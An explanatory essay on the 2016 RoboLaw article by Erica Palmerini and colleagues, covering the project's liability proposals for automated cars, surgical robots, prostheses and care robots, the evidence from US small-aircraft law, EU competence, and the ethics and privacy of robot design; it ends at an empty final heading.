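# "RoboLaw: Towards a European framework for robotics regulation" (2016) by Erica Palmerini and colleagues

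## The RoboLaw project and its proposals on liability, 2012–2014

"RoboLaw: Towards a European framework for robotics regulation" is an eight-page article that the Italian law professor Erica Palmerini and five co-authors published in an engineering journal, *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, in 2016. It summarises RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on robots, law and ethics that reported its findings in 2014.

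Palmerini coordinated the project from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. Her partners included Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the Humboldt University of Berlin and LMU Munich. Work began in March 2012 and was planned to last 24 months, but Tilburg's project page, *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*, gives the end date as 30 June 2014. The budget was about €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to an article in The Economist excerpted in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). LMU's project page, *RoboLaw*, lists the EU contribution as €1,497,966.

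The team combined lawyers, philosophers and engineers. It also consulted insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots and "cyborg associations", according to the partners' *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. The team released its recommendations, the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" (the Guidelines), on 22 September 2014 and presented them two days later at a legal affairs session of the European Parliament.

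The Guidelines deal with four kinds of robot: automated cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. The project chose these partly because of its engineers' expertise. Andrea Bertolini, a private-law researcher at Sant'Anna, described the method in *RoboLaw* (2014), an essay for the robotics website Robohub. Each chapter begins with the engineers' account of how the machine works, then discusses ethics, analyses the law that already applies and the incentives it creates, and ends with recommendations to legislators.

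Bertolini and Palmerini also wrote a paper for the Parliament session, "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe", which appears in Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues' *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014). It concisely sets out the liability proposals and the reasons for them. A footnote credits Bertolini with the chapters on liability and technical standards.

### Product liability and the chilling effect

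In most accidents, the person who caused the harm has to pay only if they were at fault, typically through carelessness, which lawyers call negligence. But under a European directive of 1985, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful the producer has been. This product liability is a form of strict liability, which means that it does not depend on proof of fault. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which can be difficult and expensive with a complicated machine.

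Strict liability is meant to make producers invest in safety, because they will bear the cost of accidents, and to compensate victims. In the Parliament paper, Bertolini argues that it does neither very well. He finds no substantial gain in safety from such rules. Disputes over whether a design was defective use up money that should reach the victim, and the uncertainty deters some victims from suing.

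Bertolini's other complaint is that fear of liability can keep useful products from being developed or sold, which is known as the chilling effect. A company that cannot estimate what its robot will cost in damages may decide not to build it. This is plausible, but the project's members were not equally confident of it. The Tilburg researchers who studied automated cars concluded only that a chilling effect was "a distinct possibility", in the words of the final report on CORDIS. The same report describes liability as a trade-off, because a heavy burden may make robots safer and the public more willing to accept them, while a light one encourages experiment. Bertolini does not measure the effect for any robot, and his main evidence comes from aircraft.

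His general remedy is to give the two jobs to different institutions. Europe's standards organisations would write narrow safety requirements for each class of robot and update them often, and producers would have to comply before they could sell. Something other than an ordinary product liability suit would then handle compensation. Bertolini considers three candidates:

- A liability exemption bars suits against the producer. It removes the chilling effect, but on its own it leaves the victim with nothing.
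- A liability cap limits what the producer can owe. The victim must still win in court, and the level is hard to get right: a high cap changes little and a low one leaves people undercompensated.
- A no-fault scheme compensates victims automatically, without first deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has the broadest one. Payment is quick and certain, though usually lower than a court would award.

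A well-known weakness of no-fault schemes is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for an accident. Bertolini accepts this and suggests countering it with administrative penalties, criminal law and safety rules.

### Four robots, four remedies

For automated cars, the proposal builds on insurance that motorists already buy. In one version, the owner must insure against harm to other people, and the insurer pays when the car malfunctions. Bertolini notes that if the insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer, the manufacturer is in roughly the same position as before, except that the insurer is the one suing. He therefore suggests exempting manufacturers whose vehicles are certified to up-to-date technical standards.

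The other version is first-party insurance, under which victims claim from their own insurer or from a special fund. They would need to prove only that a driverless car was involved. The Tilburg team thought the Swedish model deserved serious consideration as an addition to the third-party systems common elsewhere in the EU, or as a replacement for them. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Sweden*, every vehicle owner there must carry traffic insurance, with few exceptions, and an injured person can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer without anyone establishing who was primarily responsible. The Tilburg researchers differed slightly from Bertolini in that they wanted insurance to soften the chilling effect while product liability still gave manufacturers a reason to improve safety, whereas he was willing to remove that liability from certified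 cars altogether. Maurice Schellekens, who wrote the Guidelines' chapter on cars, returned to the problem in a journal article, *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015).

The project's first concern about surgical robots was whether surgeons were qualified to use them. Interviews with doctors had shown that anyone with access to a robot could operate with it, whatever their training. The project proposed a European certificate that surgeons would earn through theory, simulator practice, participation in real operations and a final exam, and renew through further courses. Common rules would also let qualified surgeons move between countries more easily.

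A patient harmed in robotic surgery can sue either the surgeon, by proving negligence, or the manufacturer, under strict liability. Since the second claim may be easier to win, Bertolini feared that patients with ordinary malpractice cases would sue manufacturers instead, and there were only a few of these worldwide. He suggested that patients sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a failure of the machine, and that the hospital then recover damages from the manufacturer if the robot had malfunctioned. He also wanted patients to get the robot's record of the operation on request. The da Vinci, the leading surgical robot, logged every command it received, but neither patients nor hospitals could normally see the log.

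The project is at its most radical on prostheses. A robotic hand turns signals from the wearer's body into movement, and because the wearer uses it for everything, the same fault might make them drop a glass or crash a car. Bertolini concludes that the producer cannot foresee the cost of claims, which could be very high and hard to insure. In his Robohub essay, he describes the producer as strictly liable for all damage a prosthesis might cause. This slightly overstates the law, since the directive requires a defect, but his point about unpredictable amounts still holds.

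He proposes a no-fault scheme for every accident involving a prosthesis, unless someone caused the accident on purpose or its cause was entirely unrelated to the prosthesis. Users could no longer sue the producer of a certified device. Producers would pay into the scheme's fund through a tax or a percentage of the price, and governments might add money as a form of disability policy. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has ratified, provides a legal basis for favouring prostheses over other products, because it commits its parties to promote the development and availability of assistive technology.

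Bertolini is least certain about care robots, which help elderly and disabled people at home. Part of the danger is that the producer escapes liability too easily. European law excuses a producer if the state of knowledge when it sold the product could not have revealed the defect, and a robot that deals with many people and settings may do things nobody could foresee. He recommends a black box to record what the robot sensed and did. He also raises the possibility of legal personhood for robots, which the European Parliament later debated as "electronic personality". Much like a company, the robot would hold its own capital, earn fees for its services and pay for damage out of that money, so whoever supplied the capital would ultimately bear the loss.

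Bertolini calls legal personhood for robots a policy choice for "merely functional purposes", which does not depend on whether the robot thinks or deserves rights. In his chapter he offers it only for some cases and adds that insurance could achieve some of the same results, but someone who read only the executive summary of the Parliament paper could easily take personhood for the project's answer on care robots. On user liability, he does not choose between leaving users to buy insurance, which burdens people who may need protection, and a no-fault plan, because the range of future robots is too wide to say which is better.

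The remedies differ largely because the markets differ. Insurers set premiums from the likelihood of an accident and its probable cost. Without data on both, they cannot set a premium and will most likely refuse cover, as Bertolini, Salvini and colleagues (2016) explain in *On Robots and Insurance*. In 2010 their university, Sant'Anna, tested DustCart, a rubbish-collecting robot, with 24 families and ten businesses in the Tuscan village of Peccioli. The university's usual insurer agreed to extend its policy, but the extra premium was not based on an exact calculation of the risk. Bertolini and colleagues thought this tolerable for an exceptional test but wholly inadequate for a product on general sale.

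Cars have millions of users and compulsory insurance, so insurers can spread the cost of a new risk. Prostheses have few users and an open-ended range of possible accidents, so Bertolini expects private insurers not to cover them and proposes a public or subsidised fund instead. With surgical robots, the hospital can meet the patient's claim first and then pursue the manufacturer. This reasoning is sensible and does not depend on how autonomous the machines are.

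### The cost that moves

A no-fault fund could make a product worth developing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a prosthesis has 1,000 users, the producer earns a margin of €5,000 on each, and research costs €3 million. Without liability, the producer makes €2 million. If each user has a 2% chance of an injury for which the producer owes €200,000, expected compensation is €4,000 per user, or €4 million in total. The producer would then expect to lose €2 million, so it doesn't build the device. If a fund pays three quarters of the compensation, the producer's share falls to €1 million and it can expect to make €1 million.

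The obvious objection is that taxpayers, or whoever else finances the fund, must now pay the other €3 million. If the producer financed the whole fund through a levy, it would again lose €2 million. It could also have covered that loss without a fund by charging each user €2,000 more, provided all 1,000 still bought the device. The case for outside money therefore has to rest on people who need the device and cannot afford it. Bertolini, Salvini and colleagues point out that many amputees already go without robotic prostheses because private health insurance will not cover the price.

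A fund can do some good even when producers finance it. If a producer does not know whether the risk is 1% or 4%, its expected liability ranges from €2 million to €8 million, and its result from breaking even to losing €6 million. A fixed levy replaces that range with a known cost. A fund also saves legal fees, which the example leaves out.

The harder part of the objection concerns safety. If a redesign costs €1 million and prevents €2 million of expected injuries by halving the risk to 1%, it is worth doing, and a producer facing full liability would do it. But if the fund pays three quarters, the redesign saves the producer only €500,000, so the producer has no financial reason to go ahead.

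Bertolini replies that, under the separation described earlier, the technical standard would require the redesign, so safety would no longer depend on the threat of a lawsuit. He adds that producers in competitive markets have their reputations to protect. His reply works if the standards are specific and current, but in 2014 they were not. By his own account, neither the International Organization for Standardization nor the European bodies had a standard specifically for robotic prostheses, and one of the European medical device directives covered everything from surgical gloves to exoskeletons. He rightly wanted better standards before exemptions, but this meant that his proposal relied on rules that nobody had yet written.

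### What the aircraft evidence supports

Bertolini also made an empirical argument. He wrote in both the Parliament paper and the essay that the United States had shielded the makers of commercial aircraft from litigation and that accidents had not increased. In the Parliament paper he added that the industry, which had been close to collapse, had prospered again. If he is right, product liability was doing little for safety and could be removed with little harm.

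The law is the US Congress's *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (GARA), and "commercial aircraft" is a misleading description of what it covers. It applies to aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers and not flying scheduled passenger services at the time of the accident. These are mostly private planes, though charter flights can qualify. GARA bars suits against the manufacturer only once the aircraft is more than 18 years old, and a replacement part starts an 18-year period of its own. Even then, it does not bar suits by people on the ground, patients on medical flights, holders of a written warranty, or victims of a manufacturer that deceived the aviation regulator. Unlike GARA, Bertolini's exemptions for certified robots would apply from the first day.

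He was right about the accidents, and could have made a stronger claim. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used records on 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and estimated that the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%. The estimate is 13.6% in their final version, published in The Journal of Law and Economics (2012), and Mother Jones quoted that figure in *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

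The fall happened because owners and pilots who could no longer sue became more careful. They retired old planes sooner, flew much less at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Manufacturers could not have changed the designs in response, because these planes had left the factory at least 18 years earlier. Tabarrok wrote in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), that producers and consumers normally both adjust when liability shifts between them, and that GARA was interesting because only consumers could. GARA is therefore a good test of how users behave, but it cannot show whether producers design less safely once nobody can sue them, which is the most important question for the RoboLaw proposals.

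GARA is an even weaker comparison for a no-fault fund. Pilots took more care under GARA because they had lost their compensation. A fund for prosthesis users would keep compensation in place while lifting liability from the producer, so neither side would have the pilots' incentive to take care. Helland and Tabarrok warned against generalising from their results, since aviation is heavily regulated and its users are well informed about safety. They also found that the decline in accidents was concentrated in minor ones.

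The aircraft record better supports the other half of Bertolini's case, the chilling effect. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% from 1981 to 2000. Here strict liability seems to have made flying more dangerous by keeping newer aircraft off the market.

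Production partly recovered after GARA. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978, 928 in 1994 and 2,816 in 2000, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. The watchdog, the General Accounting Office, called the act the most significant cause of the recovery and also credited a strong economy. However, GARA relieved manufacturers of claims over planes built decades before, some of them in the 1930s and 1940s. A company launching its first robotic hand has no old products to face claims over. It fears claims over the product it is about to sell, and GARA still allowed claims over new products.

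## The 2016 article and its case for European regulation

The liability proposals were RoboLaw's most detailed work, but the 2016 article makes a broader claim about who should regulate robots and when. Its authors are three legal scholars (Erica Palmerini, Andrea Bertolini and Bert-Jaap Koops), two philosophers (Fiorella Battaglia and Antonio Carnevale) and Pericle Salvini, who worked at Sant'Anna's robotics institute. The article appeared in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, volume 86, pages 78 to 85, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. The journal gave them an audience of engineers, few of whom would have come across a paper for a parliamentary committee.

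In the abstract, Palmerini and colleagues call on the EU to play a "pro-active policy role" so that its values and principles inform the development of technology. They explain why the project studied a small, mixed group of robots, and ask whether robotics deserves special regulation. They also discuss how ethics can influence regulation, how robots change people's vulnerabilities and capabilities, and how liability law can favour socially useful machines. They end by asking whether their findings on liability and ethics apply to other technologies.

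This account of the article is based on its abstract and its authors' companion texts. These are mainly the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini's essays, and *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (2017), a long article for lawyers by Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues that presents the project's main conclusions.

### Why the authors wanted Europe to act early

Bertolini thinks the useful question is how to regulate robots, not whether to, because existing law covers a new machine from the moment it exists. In his Robohub essay he imagines a time machine whose first passenger never comes back. The passenger's spouse could sue the inventors straight away. A judge would have to decide whether the inventors had a valid contract with the passenger, whether they were liable without fault, and whether the rules on travel through space also cover travel through time. The judge might get this wrong but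 could not refuse to decide. He also thinks people who dislike robots may do best by leaving the law alone, since some existing rules already discourage development.

This is right as far as it goes, but it only shows that doing nothing has consequences. It doesn't show that new legislation would have better ones, or that Europe should hurry. For that, Bertolini relies on an argument about international competition in the Parliament paper:

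1. A country with very strict rules raises its own companies' initial costs.
2. Competitors elsewhere develop the robot anyway and push those companies out of the market.
3. Unless the strict country expressly bans the product, the competitors later sell it there, built to another legal system's standards. Even a ban may fail if the public wants the product.

The strict country then ends up with neither the industry nor any influence over how the robots are designed. Palmerini and her colleagues think unclear rules do damage too. They report that researchers and manufacturers say they cannot judge their risks and duties until someone works out how the law applies to robots.

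Bertolini says China and South Korea were already acting. South Korea had passed a law in 2008 to promote the development and distribution of "intelligent robots". He also cites a McKinsey forecast that advanced robotics could have an economic impact of $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year by 2025, much of it from longer and healthier lives.

There is some evidence that regulation drives robot makers away. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, wrote in 2013 that the US Food and Drug Administration had few comparable devices to assess many robotic systems against. As a result, Calo reported, roboticists were marketing their products abroad or leaving the medical field. This supports the first half of Bertolini's argument, although the problem in Calo's example was an approval process that suited robots poorly, not a failure to legislate first.

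The claim that early regulators shape everyone else's standards is much weaker. Bertolini gives a plausible mechanism but does not describe a case in which it happened. The South Korean act shows that another government wanted a robot industry, but it is not evidence that exporting Korean robots spreads Korean values. Europe can also set conditions for imports. As Bertolini explains in his chapter on standards, producers must meet European requirements before they can sell machinery or medical devices in the EU. They comply to gain access to a large market, which Europe would still have if it legislated second. His worry is more reasonable for features that safety rules do not cover, such as how much a care robot records about the person it looks after. Once manufacturers have settled on a design, regulators may find it expensive to change.

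Palmerini wrote the chapters on what Europe should do with its influence. She starts from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, using it both to limit which robots are made and to identify those that deserve help. She argues that designers should build robots to protect dignity, identity, health and privacy. If neither careful design nor information for users can prevent harm to these, nobody should produce the robot, and a ban or moratorium could back this up. The Charter also covers the rights of elderly people, the integration of people with disabilities and access to healthcare, so Palmerini thinks robots that advance these should get favourable rules. Both uses of the Charter fit the EU's research policy of responsible research and innovation, under which innovation should be ethically acceptable and serve society's needs.

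A machine can pass the second test but have trouble meeting the first. A care robot may let an elderly woman stay in her own home while collecting sensitive data about everything she does there. Palmerini recognizes this conflict, but the Charter does not say which right should give way. Leenes and colleagues are franker about the politics, warning that aims such as security tend to override other considerations, so that the protection of the remaining rights is "not self-evident".

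### When to intervene, and with which instruments

David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology, pointed out in 1980 that regulators struggle to control a new technology because they know too little about its effects. Once they know enough, the technology is established and changing it is expensive or impossible. Leenes and colleagues accept this and conclude that regulators need ways to act early, even with incomplete knowledge. They also note that both premature legislation and the lack of a dependable legal framework can hold back research.

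Leenes and colleagues illustrated the problem with the revision of Europe's medical device rules, which began in 2008 and produced a text agreed by the Council and Parliament only in June 2016. They thought the new text dealt better with clinical testing and with devices that have no therapeutic purpose, but paid too little attention to cyberattacks on implants, which specialists already regarded as a pressing legal issue. Leenes and colleagues therefore wanted shorter cycles of regulation, with impact assessments, periodic evaluation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. This seems sensible, because it makes early mistakes easier to correct. But they acknowledge that flexibility weakens legal certainty, which matters to a company planning a product that will take ten years to develop.

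Palmerini faced a similar trade-off between binding legislation and soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and technical standards that influence conduct without being compulsory. Soft law has two advantages for robotics. Expert bodies can update it without waiting for a parliament, and it can cross borders as easily as research teams do. However, she finds several problems with relying on it:

- Rules that must fit many legal systems tend to be either very general or confined to technical safety. The International Organization for Standardization can say how to make a robot safe to work beside, but its standards leave the effects on fundamental rights untouched.
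- Compliance is voluntary, so companies cannot count on their competitors following the same rules.
- Private bodies write many of the standards, and they may put their own interests ahead of constitutional values.

Palmerini and colleagues propose that the EU adopt a non-binding code for robotics alongside binding law. The code would be modelled on the European Commission's 2008 code of conduct for nanoscience and nanotechnology research. Binding law would cover liability, privacy, safety standards and the qualifications of people who work with robots.

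The combination is reasonable, but Palmerini expects a lot from the voluntary code. She writes that any product that follows it should count as safe and ethically acceptable, and so as fit for sale across Europe. A non-binding code could have that effect only if a binding law gave it that status, and manufacturers would then have a strong reason to lobby over the code's wording. Leenes and colleagues later argued more cautiously that soft law can only complement a strong framework of rights. They also warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests.

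### No single definition and no single code

The RoboLaw researchers declined to start a European law of robotics by defining "robot". Bertolini (2013), in *Robots as Products*, calls the search for a definition "a pointless exercise" and examines the usual candidates. Dictionaries describe a machine that looks human and walks or talks, which leaves out robot vacuum cleaners and surgical robots. Another definition, a machine that performs a task autonomously, excludes surgical robots, which surgeons control directly, and includes cash dispensers, which nobody calls robots. The word comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* and refers to forced labour, and neither engineers nor lawyers gave it a technical meaning.

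Instead of defining "robot", the project sorted machines by what they are made of (some are only software), how autonomous they are, what they do, where they do it and how they interact with people. Leenes and colleagues went a little further and suggested that all robots share the ability to execute a program to carry out a task. They accept that this makes a traffic light a robot. A category that includes both traffic lights and driverless cars is too broad to be much use to legislators, so their attempt rather supports Bertolini's scepticism.

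Bertolini rejects a single definition of robots that would lead to one code for all of them, but he accepts narrower definitions. He points out that driverless cars cannot use public roads until legislators define them and amend the traffic code.

This is why the project studied four dissimilar machines. It chose them based on its engineers' expertise, how new and relevant each application was, and how much it might affect society. All but the cars belong to healthcare, which McKinsey had identified as one of the most promising areas. The project left out drones, and also military robots because of their complex political implications.

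The choice of robots probably made the case for helpful regulation look easier than it is. All four machines promise large benefits to patients, disabled people or road users, and the main legal worry about such machines is that nobody will build them. With a surveillance drone, legislators would worry more about restraining its use. Bertolini says the method would work for any robot, and perhaps it would, but including such a drone in the study would have tested whether it can also produce strict rules.

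Palmerini and colleagues call their method the functional approach. They first ask which rules apply to the machine now and what those rules encourage people to do. They then ask whether that result is desirable, given the rights at stake and the state of the market, and look for a better rule if it is not. The alternative, which Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017) calls the "ontological approach", is to start from what the machine is and ask whether something so autonomous can still count as an object.

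The Parliament paper illustrates this with two comparisons. A robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car can both operate unattended, but only the car raises serious legal problems. A driverless car and a prosthetic hand have little in common technically, but both raise the question of who pays when they malfunction, though the best answer can differ, as the liability proposals showed. Legislators can therefore learn very little from autonomy alone. Bertolini makes an exception for "strong autonomy", a machine's ability to set its own goals, which would force lawyers to reconsider whether the machine is still a product. In 2014 he regarded this as science fiction, and thought people shouldn't want it from a robot anyway.

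### Do robots need special law?

Calo disagrees with part of this. He defends a moderate form of robotic exceptionalism, which John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an American technology ethics institute, set out and discussed in 2014. On Calo's definition, a technology is exceptional if its widespread use would require systemic changes in the law, either to preserve the existing balance of values or to displace it. He gives six reasons for thinking that robots will meet this test:

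- They blur the line between objects and agents, so courts may need a new mixture of the rules for each.
- Their makers cannot anticipate everything they do, so fault will be hard to prove and strict liability may have to expand.
- Legislators may need a new crime of putting into use a technology that is capable of a specific harm and then causes it.
- Courts may find it less useful to ask whether an injury was reasonably foreseeable.
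- The law may have to pay more attention to reducing risks in advance, as banking law already does.
- A single authority may have to replace the many agencies that regulate robots in the United States.

Danaher was inclined to agree with Calo. He noted that most of these reasons concern gaps in liability, where a robot injures someone and no person is legally responsible.

RoboLaw's best reply is that most of Calo's reasons depend on robots behaving in ways nobody could foresee, and many robots don't behave that way. A surgical robot follows the surgeon's hands. The cost of accidents with a prosthesis is hard to predict because it has many uses, not because the device behaves unpredictably. Calo's reasons do little to justify systemic change for these machines. The reply is weaker for care robots, because Bertolini's own suggestions for them, the black box and possible legal personhood, are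 partly a response to the unforeseeable behaviour that worries Calo.

The RoboLaw researchers were also less united against exceptionalism than their slogans suggest. Leenes and colleagues say there is no room for a "Law of the Horse", the American judge Frank Easterbrook's mocking term for a separate law of cyberspace. They observe that existing law is often fairly robust, and that civil liability rules have worked for many new technologies. Yet they also argue that prostheses connected to the nervous system undermine the legal distinction between persons and things. If an artificial arm is part of its wearer, police may have to treat a search of the arm as a search of the body. Leenes and colleagues conclude that legal frameworks need revision "at a more fundamental level", which is close to Calo's definition of moderate exceptionalism, though for a different reason.

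Others had criticised the project for being too exceptionalist. At a conference at Stanford in April 2013, Aneta Podsiadla warned that overly rigid regulation might stifle innovation, and cited RoboLaw as an example. She wanted lawyers to assess the existing rules first, and concluded that robotics did not currently need regulation. Bertolini replied in a long footnote that RoboLaw had begun with an inventory of existing law, and that regulation can be flexible or even designed to encourage innovation. He added that Podsiadla had suggested a liability cap in the United States and a negligence standard in Europe, both of which would require new rules.

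Bertolini is right on the facts in this exchange, but the misunderstanding was easy to make. The project's name suggests a body of law for robots, and Leenes and colleagues still described the aim of the Guidelines as a framework for a European "robolaw". The criticism evidently persisted, because Palmerini (2017), in *Regulating Robotics in Europe*, included a section on RoboLaw and the "robotic exceptionalism" critique.

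### Did the EU have the power to act?

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, or "competence", to do so. Palmerini and her colleagues base their case for European regulation mainly on healthcare. They cite the public health article of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (Article 168) and add that different national rules for the same device could obstruct trade. The EU had passed a directive on clinical trials of medicines in 2001 for a similar reason.

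The paper's case for European regulation works for the safety of medical robots, because Article 168 TFEU allows the EU to set quality and safety standards for medical devices. Article 168 does not allow the EU to harmonise national health law in general. The Charter of Fundamental Rights cannot provide that power either, because under its own terms it does not extend the EU's competences.

The more general basis is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws where the single market requires it. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), Sybe de Vries questioned at a seminar in Utrecht that year whether Article 114 would be enough for the EU to give robots legal personality. He thought someone might invoke it in future, but that an entirely new European civil law for robots would be difficult to achieve.

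In RoboLaw's defence, most of its proposals did not need a new civil law. An exemption for certified robots, for example, would only amend the existing product liability directive. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, also named Article 114 as the basis for legislation. The vote shows political support but cannot settle whether the article allows such legislation. Article 114 excludes tax measures, for instance, so the prosthesis fund would need another legal basis if the EU financed it through a tax, which was one of Bertolini's options.

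Palmerini and colleagues concede that regulating human enhancement, the use of technology to exceed ordinary human abilities, "apparently" falls outside the EU's direct competence, but they argue that national laws would still conflict. A clinic in a country that permits an enhancement might advertise in one that bans it, and the country with the ban would have to decide whether to treat enhanced visitors differently. They recommend a public debate, more research and European guidelines, which the EU could issue without new powers.

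## What the authors wanted from ethics and design

In the abstract of the 2016 article, Palmerini and colleagues list the "direct and indirect role" that ethics can play in regulating technology as one of their topics, but they do not define the two roles there. Judging from the project's other texts, ethics probably plays a direct role when engineers build a value such as privacy into a robot, and an indirect role when it influences the people who write or interpret the law. In their final report on CORDIS, the project partners treat ethics as part of the legal analysis, which should affect how legislators draft new rules, and they also want ethicists to examine the design of the machine.

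Building ethical requirements into a technology during design is now called "ethics by design". The abstract does not use the phrase, but Palmerini comes close to the idea in the Parliament paper by calling for designers to protect dignity and privacy.

### The project's ethical method

The researchers worked out a method for analysing each robot, which has roughly four steps:

1. Find the values already built into the device. A care robot that sends video to a relative by default, for example, already favours safety over privacy.
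2. Map the debate about it, both in public and in the academic literature, because the two tend to raise different concerns.
3. Bring in the people whom the robot will affect, and examine the moral assumptions behind their positions.
4. Ask which values the design should carry, and how.

The researchers thought that technology, society and morality shape one another, so the right questions to ask about a robot depend on where people will use it. For this reason, they declined to apply one general ethical theory to every robot. They wanted to improve democratic debate about robots and concentrated on problems likely to arise in the short and medium term.

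This is a good way to discover what people care about, but it doesn't settle which value should take priority when values conflict. Leenes and colleagues write that regulators need an "anchor point" to resolve such conflicts, and they propose Europe's shared human rights. Those rights can conflict too, so the outcome depends a lot on who takes part in the discussion. The project sent out online questionnaires and held three meetings, in Reading, Munich and Pisa. The partners mention that care associations were involved, but they mention no organisation of older people, who would have to live with the care robots.

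The project also used the method to practise the EU's policy of responsible research and innovation. RoboLaw's partners say they followed this policy both in how they worked and in what they recommended. In a British version of the idea, which Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) describe in *Robot Accident Investigation*, researchers are meant to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purpose, engage with people outside their field, and then act on what they learn.

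Winfield and colleagues extend this responsibility beyond design to a robot's operation, repair and recycling. They imagine a grandmother who collapses at home while her care robot wanders about without calling for help. Even if the robot had undergone a careful ethical analysis before it was sold, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot failed to help, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to investigate.

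### Cars and care robots

The Tilburg researchers concluded that safety is an important value for automated cars but not the only one, and sometimes perhaps not the most important. Under certain conditions, a society or an individual might put comfort, driving pleasure, freedom, privacy or equality first.

Leenes and colleagues explain why it is hard to assess how self-driving cars affect freedom. People who enjoy the empty roads and sense of control shown in car advertisements will become passengers in their own cars, but blind or elderly people who could not drive before will gain freedom. Regulators then have to decide whether to follow existing attitudes or try to change them, as governments have done with campaigns for seat belts and against smoking.

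One of the "certain conditions" should surely be that the risk falls on the person making the choice. A motorist who insists on driving for pleasure also puts pedestrians at risk. Privacy is easier to defend against demands for safety, because a car could drive just as safely without keeping a permanent record of its owner's journeys.

Care robots might give people food or medication, help them bathe, or remind them of things. The partners report that critics fear people could lose their dignity by becoming isolated or dependent on devices. Winfield and colleagues also point to psychological harms that an ordinary safety test would miss, such as a user believing that the robot cares about them.

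Robots may also affect their users' autonomy. Even turning off a forgotten cooker overrides the user's control slightly. Leenes and colleagues cite a warning by Amanda and Noel Sharkey, two British researchers, that this could lead to "authoritarian robotics", in which machines in effect imprison old people to protect them from danger outdoors. They also give the opposite argument, that constant monitoring may let someone move about freely and make mistakes, because help will come if something goes wrong.

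The most useful example is a smart home that engineers adapted for a man with dementia. The system turned off the cooker or the taps if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. Leenes and colleagues credit this compromise to consultation and customisation, which RoboLaw's method recommends. But this is only one man's case, and an override protects him only while he understands the danger. Design features also can't do much about isolation. A robot with an excellent override can still replace a human carer's visits, and whether it does depends on families, care providers and the governments that fund them.

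### Privacy by design

The researchers came closest to giving technical instructions when they discussed privacy. A robot that records people has to comply with data protection law, and engineers can build some of the law's requirements into the robot, an approach known as privacy by design. In the final report on CORDIS, the project partners suggest that the robot's software could encrypt data and control who has access to it. The robot could also ask for consent on its display and take the answer through a keypad or other input device. Leenes and colleagues add that it could blur faces automatically and delete recordings after use.

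The partners expected compliance to be manageable in most cases and thought that built-in privacy would make the public more willing to accept robots. However, they saw a difficulty for manufacturers that sell internationally, because a design that satisfies European law may not suit other countries.

Consent is much harder to design for than encryption or access control, which an engineer can test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Leenes and colleagues ask whether the user of a care robot would have to consent to every important decision or only once, when setting it up. They also ask who consents for visitors, and whether a child or a dependent patient can give informed consent at all. Repeated requests would make the robot slow and irritating,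 but a user who is asked only once may soon forget what they agreed to. Either way, the user may press a button without understanding the question.

Authorised people could also misuse the data. Leenes and colleagues point out that an insurance company might own the care robot and program it to nudge the user towards a lifestyle the company prefers. Access control would not prevent this, because the company would have access.

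### Changing vulnerabilities and capabilities

The abstract also describes how robots transform people's vulnerabilities and capabilities. The project took its idea of capabilities partly from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who built on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something, which a person may choose not to use. Nussbaum lists ten central ones, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. Regulators can use this idea to ask which capabilities a robot strengthens or weakens, whether or not its user is ill.

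This helps because the usual distinction between therapy and enhancement is unclear. Neil Harbisson, who cannot see colour, has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. It makes up for his condition but also lets him perceive colours that no human eye can see. In her chapter on enhancement in the Parliament paper, Palmerini argues that the distinction relies on ideas of health and normal functioning that vary between cultures and change over time. She accepts that it still has a practical use, since health systems and insurers have to decide what to pay for. The distinction also mattered in law, because Europe at the time had strict rules for medical devices and none for devices made for enhancement.

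Palmerini and colleagues do not think human enhancement can be left entirely to personal choice. If many people enhance themselves, others may feel pressure to do the same, and those who cannot get the technology may face discrimination. Widespread enhancement could also change what counts as normal or disabled. They therefore want people to be free to refuse, and give the example of deaf people who decline cochlear implants because they regard deafness as part of their identity.

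She also argues, following the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that technologies which reduce suffering and disability always create new vulnerabilities, such as dependence on the technology itself. This is probably true, but it is a reason to reject a device only if the new vulnerability is worse than the old one. An amputee who relies on a company to maintain a robotic hand may still be far better off than without it. Palmerini also suggests that frailty and dependence may make us better people, which is less persuasive because the same argument would apply equally to glasses and vaccines. She uses it only to reject the view that society should welcome any enhancement that increases total wellbeing. Her concerns about pressure and unequal access are better reasons for rejecting that view.

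### The limits of regulating through design

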